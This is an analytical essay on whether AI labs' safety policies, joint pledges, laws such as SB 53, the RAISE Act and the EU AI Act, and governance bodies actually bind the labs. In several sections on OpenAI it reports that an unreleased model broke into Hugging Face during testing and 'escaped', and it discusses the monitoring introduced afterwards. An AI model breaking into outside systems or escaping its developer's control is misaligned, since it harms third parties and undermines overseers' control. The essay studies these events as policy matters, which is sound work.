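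Ambiguous tests are also a problem for the new policy. Anthropic replaced detailed lists of safeguards with a requirement for a "strong argument" that a model is safe, but it accepts that developers may disagree about what counts as one. Outsiders can more easily check whether a company has installed a specific safeguard than whether its argument is strong enough.

### The new policy's first tests

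Anthropic has so far done much of what the new policy requires. It published its *Risk Report* (2026) in August, with a section on how the policy had changed. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it also developed an automated system for finding weaknesses in its safeguards, almost three months ahead of schedule. These steps took work, but they did not require the company to hold back a valuable product.

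The research threshold is a harder test. It is met if AI progress is at least twice as fast as it would be without significant help from AI, or if Anthropic expects it to be. AI must also be a plausible cause of much of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) tracks Anthropic's statements about this threshold. In August, the company reported that progress had sped up by a factor of less than two. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed that part of the report and calculated from its confidential figures that the factor was 1.97. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

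On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a filing for its planned stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its forecasts for future models, and did not think that its newest released model met the threshold by itself. Narrowing the definition in July therefore did not let Anthropic avoid the threshold for long. But outsiders can't fully check the decision, because the company kept some of its forecasts confidential.

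Meeting the threshold requires Anthropic to carry out the security and monitoring plans it listed, and its next Risk Report may need a full external review. Anthropic would have to delay its models only in one of the situations involving competitors.

Anthropic went further on 30 November. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security work could keep up. The pause could lose Anthropic a lot of revenue, so it is evidence that the company will sometimes accept a financial loss for safety. It is weaker evidence that the policy holds, since Anthropic chose to pause and can choose to resume. The research threshold also concerns how Anthropic uses AI to develop its next models, and pausing public releases doesn't necessarily slow that work.

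### OpenAI reaches its highest threshold

OpenAI's framework faced a more direct test. Version 2 requires OpenAI to halt development of a model with a "Critical" capability until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had a Critical ability to carry out cyberattacks.

OpenAI paused work on Astra. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company also put its largest training run on hold and paused another kind of training for about two weeks. OpenAI introduced monitoring that adds about 20% to the computing power needed, and required it when training its most capable models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold and described stronger safeguards.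 The company has since released the model.

OpenAI therefore seems to have followed the main steps of its rule, even though this delayed its work. But it also wrote the standard for resuming work and decided when it had met that standard. The delay lasted weeks, so we don't know whether OpenAI would have kept to the rule if suitable safeguards had taken years to develop.

The rule also may not stay in force. In August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, because it no longer suited the models the company was building. OpenAI had always planned to update the framework before reaching the Critical level, but it began this rewrite only after it had evidence that it might already have reached that level.

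The framework had also failed to prevent a serious incident. During testing, an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave this incident as one of two signs that the risks were growing. OpenAI was not running its new monitoring on the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. A company that applies strict safeguards only to models it considers dangerous has to recognise the danger in time.

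The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assesses these dangers, in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

Google DeepMind's framework has not faced a publicly known test of this kind. Google has kept a framework in force since 2024 and revised it openly, but we can't tell whether Google would delay an important model for long to comply with it.

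### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

OpenAI's clearest promise was to give a new team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years. The team, announced that month, was meant to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people.

The promise did not cover computing power that OpenAI acquired later, so if its total capacity grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2% of the new total. OpenAI also set no schedule and gave outsiders no way to check how much the team received.

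Ten months later, both leaders of the team left and OpenAI dissolved it, moving the remaining staff to other groups. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. Fortune reported, citing several people familiar with the team, that the team never received close to 20% and that the company repeatedly turned down its requests.

The four years do not end until July 2027, so OpenAI could in theory still devote the promised amount to similar research. But the team that was supposed to use it lasted less than a year and, if the reports are right, OpenAI failed to follow through even while the team existed. Alignment research continued elsewhere in the company, which may have served part of the promise's purpose.

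The 20% that OpenAI now devotes to monitoring applies to particular training runs, and the company accepted it after a model had escaped. By contrast, the 2023 promise required OpenAI to set aside computing power for a more distant danger while its other teams wanted to use it immediately.

### Joint pledges

Companies have also made joint promises, which could in principle keep a company from falling behind because it is careful. In May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set.

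Many companies signed the pledge, and others joined later. About a dozen companies had published a framework by early 2025, but several signatories had not. In August 2025, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking the pledge by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before publishing detailed safety information. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments.

The Seoul pledge remains in force, but each company sets its own thresholds and can weaken its obligations by changing them. Anthropic's old promise to pause closely matched the strictest part of the pledge. Its new policy matches less closely because it lets Anthropic continue even if the industry's overall risk is high, as long as Anthropic explains why. No signatory is publicly known to have abandoned a model because of the pledge, so the strictest part is still untested.

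The White House Joint Commitment of September 2026 is a soft commitment because it is "morally binding" but has no penalty. It has been in force for only about three months, and there is no publicly known case of a signatory having to give up something valuable to keep it. The Dumfries House Principles date from December 2026, so it is too early to judge more than who has signed them.

These pledges may still work without a penalty. The pawnshop promise without a late fee had no detectable effect, but the clinic appointments in Malawi did, perhaps because a member of staff was expecting each man. A joint pledge is more like the appointment if it has a date, a specific task and someone who will notice if a company doesn't do it. The Seoul deadline for publishing frameworks met these conditions better than the promise to stop developing a dangerous model, which leaves each company to decide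 when it applies.

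## Which laws and outside bodies can bind an AI lab?

A lab can't rewrite a law the way it can rewrite its own safety policy. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws on the most capable AI models, and American consumer-protection law covers companies that mislead the public. These laws aren't commitment devices in the strict sense, because others impose them, but they can penalize a company for breaking a plan it wrote itself. Anthropic and OpenAI have also each given another body power over who sits on their boards.

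### What the laws require

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The law, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million, who must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

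These developers must also:

- publish summaries of their risk assessments by the time they release a new model
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury
- give staff who work on these risks an anonymous way to report dangers inside the company, and not punish them for going to the authorities.

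The last duty helps with a problem Schelling raised, which is that somebody has to notice a breach. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier draft would also have required annual outside audits from 2030. The final law only requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors, and it sets no minimum safeguards.

New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to "implement, publish, and adhere to" similar frameworks, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the amendments, signed in March 2026,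 as aligning the act with California's law, which has no such ban. But New York also created an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write further rules (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

The EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can order a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model.

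| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act (general-purpose models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who enforces it | California's attorney general | New York's attorney general and Department of Financial Services | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
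| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 |

### Breaking a policy or rewriting it

SB 53 legally requires a company to follow its own framework, but the company can still change the framework. For example, a lab whose framework promises a month of outside testing before each release could remove that promise if it wanted to release a model immediately.

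1. If it releases the model without the testing, it has failed to comply with its framework. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million.
2. If it first deletes the promise and then releases the model, it has complied with the framework in force at the time.
3. In the second case, the lab must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days of the change. The public might therefore learn the reasons only after the release.

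The law doesn't say what counts as a good justification, and no official has to approve it.

The framework must still cover ten topics, including risk thresholds and safeguards. Developers also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A published justification also gives specialists something to criticise, which matters in Lohmann's theory because an audience can punish a bad excuse only if it can recognise one.

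A lab can also leave its strictest promises out of the framework it is legally required to follow. That framework can be separate from the lab's voluntary policy, as OpenAI's California framework is. Breaking a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy would not in itself violate the duty to comply with the framework, although a false statement about the promise could still be illegal.

Even when a promise is in the framework, a lab and its critics may disagree about what it means. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had intended those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods. No fine under SB 53 is publicly known, so we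 don't know how a court would read such a clause.

European law gives a lab less freedom to weaken its obligations by rewriting its framework, because the AI Act itself requires it to assess and reduce systemic risk. But the act doesn't specify exactly which safeguards are enough, so a lab and the Commission could still disagree about whether a weaker framework meets that requirement.

### How large are the fines?

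*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is about $183 million a day. At that rate, Anthropic takes in the $1 million maximum fine under SB 53 in about eight minutes and the $3 million maximum under the RAISE Act in about 24 minutes. A hundred maximum fines under SB 53 would equal about 13 hours of revenue.

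How the fine compares with the cost of obeying matters more. If delaying a model for a week cost Anthropic just 1% of that week's revenue, the company would lose about $13 million. A company that cared only about money and expected no other consequences would pay a single American fine rather than delay the model.

Before the amendments, New York's planned penalties were ten times as large. A developer could have been fined $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Even $30 million would be about four hours of Anthropic's revenue.

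The European maximum is much higher. A company that matched Anthropic's third-quarter revenue in all four quarters would have annual revenue of about $67 billion, and its maximum fine would be about $2 billion, or 11 days of revenue. The act uses turnover from the previous financial year, so the maximum fine would be a smaller share of a fast-growing company's current revenue.

Besides a fine, a company that breaks these laws risks a lawsuit that could reveal internal documents and damage its reputation. The Commission can also withdraw a model from the European market, which could cost the company far more than the fine.

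### When a public promise misleads consumers

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a much older law against unfair or deceptive business practices. Under its usual test, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and matters to their decisions. The law can therefore cover a promise the company never meant to be legally binding. The FTC has often used it against companies that broke their own privacy policies.

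Rewriting a promise doesn't always protect a company from legal action. In 2004, the FTC brought a case against Gateway Learning, which sold the reading programme Hooked on Phonics. The company had promised not to share customers' data, then changed its privacy policy and shared data it had already collected. The FTC treated this as unfair. Those customers had handed over their data under the old promise, whereas an AI company's customers rarely give up anything so specific in return for a safety policy. A policy that openly allows amendments is also less likely to mislead them. The FTC would probably have a stronger case against a lab that claimed to use a safeguard when it did not.

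The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. Instead, it seeks an order that tells the company what to do. The order can turn a promise the company was free to revise into a duty it can't change without permission, and the company can face large penalties for breaking the order. Facebook accepted a privacy order in 2012 and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for violating it.

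The FTC is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported the inquiry in September, after both companies had come under scrutiny over security incidents they had not previously disclosed. In October, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). It reportedly wanted documents about the incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. On 26 October, it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). Anthropic has warned that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

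A subpoena is a demand for evidence and doesn't mean a company has broken the law. The inquiry shows that the FTC can make labs explain their conduct without a new AI law, but it hasn't yet shown that the FTC can make them keep a safety promise.

### Laws can change too

A lab can't repeal a law by itself, but a legislature can, and US federal law can override state law. SB 53 has a clause stating that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

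There have been several attempts to override or weaken state AI laws:

- In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill.
- In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reported. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself.
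- In June 2026, two members of the House, one from each party, published a draft bill with a three-year limit on state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* explains that states could not make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models" during that time. Large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks under federal law instead.
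- In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override state AI laws but let the federal government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

Neither draft is known to have become law. A federal law that overrode state laws could still bind the labs, since a federal power to block a model would be much stronger than anything in SB 53. The House draft could weaken the rules if its duties proved easier to meet than the state ones.

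In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, by up to 16 months. The duties for general-purpose models were already in force, and the proposal did not suspend them.

AI companies and their leaders also try to influence who writes the laws. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund a political group that opposed the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards. Changing a law this way is slower and less certain than amending a company policy, and other people can resist it.

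### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Even where the law is weak, a company could bind itself by delegating decisions to people who should care less about short-term gains, as a government does when it appoints a strict central banker. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by Anthropic's lawyers, describes an arrangement in which a group of experts gradually gains the power to elect a majority of the company's directors.

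The trustees hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its planned stock market listing. The shares carry no vote on other stockholder matters, and the trustees have no financial interest in the company. *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026), a Reuters story republished by Ya Libnan, reports that the trustees will choose four of the seven directors. Stockholders will elect the other three, but Anthropic's seven co-founders will together hold 50.1% of the votes in those elections.

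The trustees can't directly forbid Anthropic to release a model. The filing gives them no authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. To stop a release, they would have to persuade or replace the directors, who would then have to overrule or dismiss the managers. Anthropic writes in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it expects the trustees to focus on long-term issues and extreme events, such as whether leaders have good reason to test future models for catastrophic risks.

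Even choosing a majority of the board requires the trustees to appoint directors. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) pointed out that one of the four board seats they fill had been empty since May. That left three directors chosen by the trustees and three chosen by stockholders, so the trustees' directors could not outvote the others, and the chief executive could break most ties.

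It is harder to tell who can remove the trustees' power. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so Anthropic's managers can't easily replace them. Converting their special share into an ordinary one requires their consent and large majorities of other stockholders. But when Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. It described this as a failsafe for an experimental arrangement.

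Critics object that outsiders can't judge how strong the trust is without knowing the size of that majority. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trustees could do anything stockholders disliked. It also raised concerns about a clause that lets some stockholders enforce the trust agreement, though this may be less worrying because enforcing the rules is different from changing them. In early October 2026, loops reported that the agreement was still not public.

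The listing would give the founders a large role in any attempt to overrule the trustees. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees to overrule them together. If he is right, the trust could protect Anthropic's mission from outside investors but would be much weaker against founders and employees who act together. That matters because both groups may face the same temptation to keep up with rivals. But employees who take the mission seriously could refuse to help the founders weaken the trust.

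The founders' special voting share starts to expire when two or fewer founders or their successors remain. Mowshowitz expects the trustees to become more powerful as founders leave, but he sees them as a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. So far the trustees have chosen directors, but they are not publicly known to have removed one or forced managers to give up something the company wanted.

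### The dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive

OpenAI's board has faced a much harder test. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a subsidiary in 2019 to raise money from investors. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and owed its duty to the mission of ensuring that highly capable AI benefits humanity.

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the legal power to do this, and Altman lost his job immediately. But they gave few details, and pressure to reverse the decision grew quickly. Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, also signed.

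Within five days, Altman had an agreement to return. Only one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him, Adam D'Angelo, stayed on the board.

The board used its formal power to remove Altman, but it could not make the decision last. Employees could have moved to Microsoft, leaving the board in control of a company that could do little. Many also had a financial reason to want Altman back, because OpenAI was arranging for them to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. They may also have trusted Altman or thought the board had acted unfairly.

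The episode tested whether a board could dismiss a popular chief executive, and only indirectly whether it could enforce a safety commitment. A law firm that reviewed it for OpenAI found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Staff might have supported the board if it had dismissed him for a clear breach of a safety rule, especially if it had explained why.

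In June 2024, current and former OpenAI employees wrote in an open letter that they did not believe "bespoke structures of corporate governance" were enough to ensure effective oversight. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee quoted the letter when it considered SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor later vetoed.

### OpenAI's restructuring

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a new structure in which the nonprofit would give up control of the company. The nonprofit's own board could approve this change, but the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, have legal powers to protect charitable assets. After talks with both, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control.

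OpenAI completed a different restructuring that October. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares in the new company and the right to appoint and remove its directors. The company became a public benefit corporation, which has to balance its investors' interests with a public purpose. The attorneys general agreed not to object, subject to several conditions:

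- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and not stockholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require stronger safeguards or stop the release of a model, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair can't sit on the company's board but can observe its meetings.
- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including that chair, must not be directors of the company.
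- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of major changes to its governance.

The committee has more direct power than Anthropic's trustees, since it can stop a particular model without replacing anyone. It can do this even when the Preparedness Framework permits a release, so weakening that framework doesn't remove its power. But it is less independent than the trustees. When OpenAI restructured, most of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, including Altman. The conditions require only two Foundation directors to be off the company's board, so most of the people overseeing the company can also be responsible for running it.

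The attorneys general also made concessions, such as letting OpenAI remove the limits on investors' profits that it had introduced in 2019. People may disagree about whether the conditions were strict enough, but the nonprofit kept a power that the original plan would have taken away.

### Is any of this irrevocable?

None of these arrangements is irrevocable. Legislatures can repeal laws, and courts can modify orders. Large enough majorities can change Anthropic's trust, and OpenAI could ask the attorneys general to accept different conditions. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has planned for its trustees' special shares to disappear in order to "preserve long-term flexibility". Deleting a model would remove an option only until the company trained another one.

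In practice, it matters whose agreement a company needs and whether that person or body has ever refused. Under most of these arrangements, no outsider has yet had to stop a lab from doing something it badly wanted to do.

| Arrangement | Hardest publicly known test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI board's power over the chief executive | Dismissal in November 2023 | He returned within five days |
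| Attorneys general's power over OpenAI's nonprofit | Plan to end nonprofit control | The nonprofit kept control |
| OpenAI committee's power to stop a release | None | Untested |
| Anthropic trustees' power over the board | Choosing directors | No known conflict with managers |
| SB 53 | Complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex | No known fine |
| RAISE Act | Not yet in force | Untested |
| EU fines for general-purpose models | None | Untested |
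| FTC action on labs' safety claims | Inquiry in 2026 | No known outcome |

Unlike OpenAI's board, the attorneys general didn't depend on the company, which may be why they succeeded where the board failed. Employees could not pressure them by threatening to quit, and investors could not replace them. OpenAI also needed their cooperation, because SoftBank, a large investor, could have cut its funding by billions of dollars if the restructuring had not gone through by the end of 2025. The attorneys general can still go to court if OpenAI breaks the conditions, but they probably had the most bargaining power while OpenAI was waiting for them to let the deal proceed.

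## Does preferring revisable policies show that a lab misjudges its future conduct?

AI labs mostly keep the power to revise their own safety policies, much as most people refuse to stake their own money on keeping a plan. Many of those people overestimate how well they will behave, so it is tempting to conclude that labs do too. The argument runs as follows:

1. When a safety policy becomes costly, a lab will give near-term money and competition more weight than its founders planned.
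2. The lab declines devices that would bind it.
3. People who decline binding devices underestimate their own future bias.
4. So the lab underestimates its bias too, and its policies will not hold.

The conclusion makes two separate claims, that a lab misjudges its future conduct and that it will break its policy. A lab could foresee breaking its policy and still break it, and a lab that misjudges itself might keep its policy because it never faces a serious temptation.

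### Pressure and bias

Labs are under pressure. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can drive a "race to the bottom" that worsens AI's risks. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's company was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. According to a New York Times investigation cited in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

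However, labs sometimes accept delays. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. The company wanted more time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

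Pressure is also different from present bias. Suppose a lab plans in January to spend an extra month testing its autumn model. It expects the delay to cost $50 million and values the added safety at $80 million. If a rival's release doubles the cost of delay to $100 million, even a lab with no present bias would skip the extra month. If the cost is still $50 million in the autumn and the lab skips the month anyway, present bias is a better explanation. Outsiders rarely see these figures, so they usually can't tell why a lab skipped the testing.

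### What does declining a device tell us?

It isn't clear that labs have turned down many binding commitments. Marketers visited savers in the Philippines and offered them a ready-made contract, but nobody sells such contracts to AI labs. A lab could still design its own, for example by giving a third party $1 billion that it would forfeit if it released a model before finishing certain tests. No leading lab has announced anything like this.

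When someone clearly refuses a commitment device, we still learn little about how well they know themselves. The grocery experiment by Sadoff and colleagues found a clear link between weak self-control and refusal, but even there, customers who refused to give up future swaps were only 8 percentage points more likely to have swapped items before than customers overall (about 54%, compared with 46%).

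Learning about one's bias can even make a commitment device less attractive, as it did for the gym members who came to expect to miss their target. A lab might likewise refuse a large penalty because it knows it could fail to keep its commitment.

Uncertainty gives labs another reason to avoid fixed rules. Amodei notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years, AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Rules written for the earlier models might be useless or harmful for the later ones. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which summarises the company's policy proposals, describes policymaking as "built for a slower world".

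This is a good reason to make a policy revisable, but not to let the lab alone decide when to revise it. Anthropic, for instance, could require its trustees to approve any weakening of its policy instead of only consulting them. An outside body might be slow or refuse too often, but a lab that wanted both flexibility and protection from temptation would have some reason to accept those risks.

### Who in a lab is doing the predicting?

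A person who overestimates their willpower has one set of beliefs about it, whereas a lab's directors, managers and researchers may disagree about how the lab will behave. The people who wrote a policy may also have left by the time following it requires a sacrifice.

Jackson and Yariv showed in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (2014) that a group can also behave as if it were present-biased when none of its members is. Suppose two directors have equal influence. One gives payoffs the same weight whenever they arrive, and the other halves a payoff's weight for each year of waiting. They are considering a safeguard that would lower payoffs by 8 units next year and raise them by 10 the year after.

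| | Patient director | Impatient director | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning a year ahead | −8 + 10 = +2 | −4 + 2.5 = −1.5 | +0.25 |
| When the cost arrives | −8 + 10 = +2 | −8 + 5 = −3 | −0.5 |

If the lab follows the average, it adopts the safeguard in its plan and abandons it a year later. Neither director has changed their mind, and both may have expected the reversal. In Jackson and Yariv's experiments, about three quarters of participants who chose on behalf of others showed present bias.

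Executives can be overconfident too. In *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), Ben-David, Graham and Harvey asked American chief financial officers for a range that they were 80% sure would contain the stock market's return. The actual return fell inside their range only 36% of the time. But they were predicting the market, which is different from predicting their own conduct.

### What if the problem is the rivals?

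Bryan and colleagues' definition of a commitment device covers only plans that are at risk because of the person who made them. A lab's plan may be at risk because of other labs. Suppose two labs can each develop AI slowly or quickly, with these payoffs:

- If both go slowly, each gets 6.
- If both go fast, each gets 3.
- If only one goes fast, it gets 8 and the other gets 0.

Each lab does better by going fast, whatever the other does, so both end up with 3. A lab that binds itself to go slowly while its rival remains free gets 0. Even a lab that is neither biased nor naive should therefore refuse to bind itself alone, but welcome a rule that binds both. A fine of more than 3 for going fast would keep both labs slow.

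*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts, Santos and colleagues, 2022) applies a richer version of this idea to AI labs. In its model, developers choose whether to join a binding safety agreement, and those who join and break it face a penalty. This arrangement leads to better results than punishing all risky development, which can discourage work worth doing. But the developers in the model aren't mistaken about their own future conduct, so it doesn't help us tell whether real developers are.

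Bryan and colleagues note that people may want commitment devices to control themselves or to influence others. A lab's support for binding rules therefore doesn't prove that it distrusts its own future decisions.

### What if the promise was meant as publicity?

A lab may also make a promise because announcing it benefits the lab. In June 2026, days after confidentially filing to sell shares, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reported that critics had long accused the company of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by describing them as dangerously good. Some sceptics saw the proposal as a way to attract regulation while Anthropic kept racing ahead, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

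Evidence from climate policy shows that a company can benefit from a promise even if it doesn't keep it. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, published in *Nature Climate Change* in 2025, Jiang, Kim and Lu followed 1,041 companies that had set targets for cutting emissions by 2020:

- 633 companies (61%) met their targets.
- 88 (8%) missed them.
- 320 (31%) stopped reporting on them, so the targets simply disappeared.

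Announcing a target had brought companies better press coverage and higher environmental ratings. The researchers found no clear penalty for missing one, whether in share prices, press coverage, ratings or shareholder proposals. The press reported on only three of the 88 failures.

A company could therefore set a target to get publicity without misjudging its future conduct. But the study doesn't show what the companies expected when they set their targets, so some may have been sincere and overconfident. Many met their targets, although the fall in economic activity in 2020 may have helped them. AI labs are under closer scrutiny than most of these companies. Journalists and researchers notice when a lab rewrites its safety policy, so a lab would probably find it harder to drop a promise unnoticed.

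### How could we tell these explanations apart?

The explanations can overlap, since one lab may misjudge itself, fear its rivals and enjoy good publicity. But they lead us to expect somewhat different behaviour:

| Explanation | Forecasts and conduct | Exits written in advance | Amendments | Rules that bind everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lab misjudges itself | Expects to comply, then doesn't | Few, because it sees no need | Looser when a term is about to bind | Sees little need for them |
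| It values flexibility | Predicts its compliance fairly well | Based on new evidence | Looser or stricter as evidence changes | Wants rules that are easy to update |
| It fears rivals | Expects to comply if rivals do | Based on rivals' conduct | Looser when rivals catch up | Supports them, even if they are strict |
| It wants publicity | Privately doubts it will comply | Vague | Looser when few people are watching | Supports them in public, weakens them in private |

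The most direct test would be for staff to privately record, before a policy took effect, how likely they thought the lab was to keep each promise in it. If they gave each of 20 promises a 90% chance, they would expect the lab to keep about 18. If it kept only 12, they had probably misjudged the lab's conduct, unless one unexpected event had broken many promises at once. No lab has published forecasts like these.

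The test would have to separate a lab's mistakes about its own conduct from its mistakes about its technology. When an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do, but that doesn't show that the company had overestimated its own willingness to follow rules. The breach seemed to change how OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saw the risks. He later said that "we may have to pace" AI development to give society time to prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

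Anthropic's promise to pause had exceptions for an extreme emergency and for a rival with weaker safeguards, which is evidence that the company was not completely naive about its future conduct. Someone there evidently expected that the promise might become too hard to keep. But in February 2026, Anthropic dropped the promise without using either exception, so it had not foreseen all its reasons for wanting to drop it.

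Anthropic made that revision when the policy's terms were about to matter, which is consistent with misjudgement, fear of rivals or a response to new evidence. By contrast, it delayed training later in the year and probably lost part of its lead as a result, which is harder to explain if it wanted only publicity.

### Who has asked for binding rules?

On 28 July 2026, staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and other companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if necessary. Nolan (2026) reported that it had more than 1,200 signatures by the next day, including some from senior executives. Willison (2026) later reported 1,324 signatures, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

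The signatories wanted the ability to slow down later, not a binding limit now. Still, people who were sure that each lab would slow down by itself when necessary would have had little reason to sign, so the statement is evidence that many people at the labs did not expect voluntary restraint to be enough. It is weaker evidence about the labs themselves, because most signatories don't decide when their employer trains or releases a model.

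According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI responded that the world might need to pace AI development "at some point in the future" and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the government. In June, OpenAI had argued that no single lab should decide the pace of AI development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

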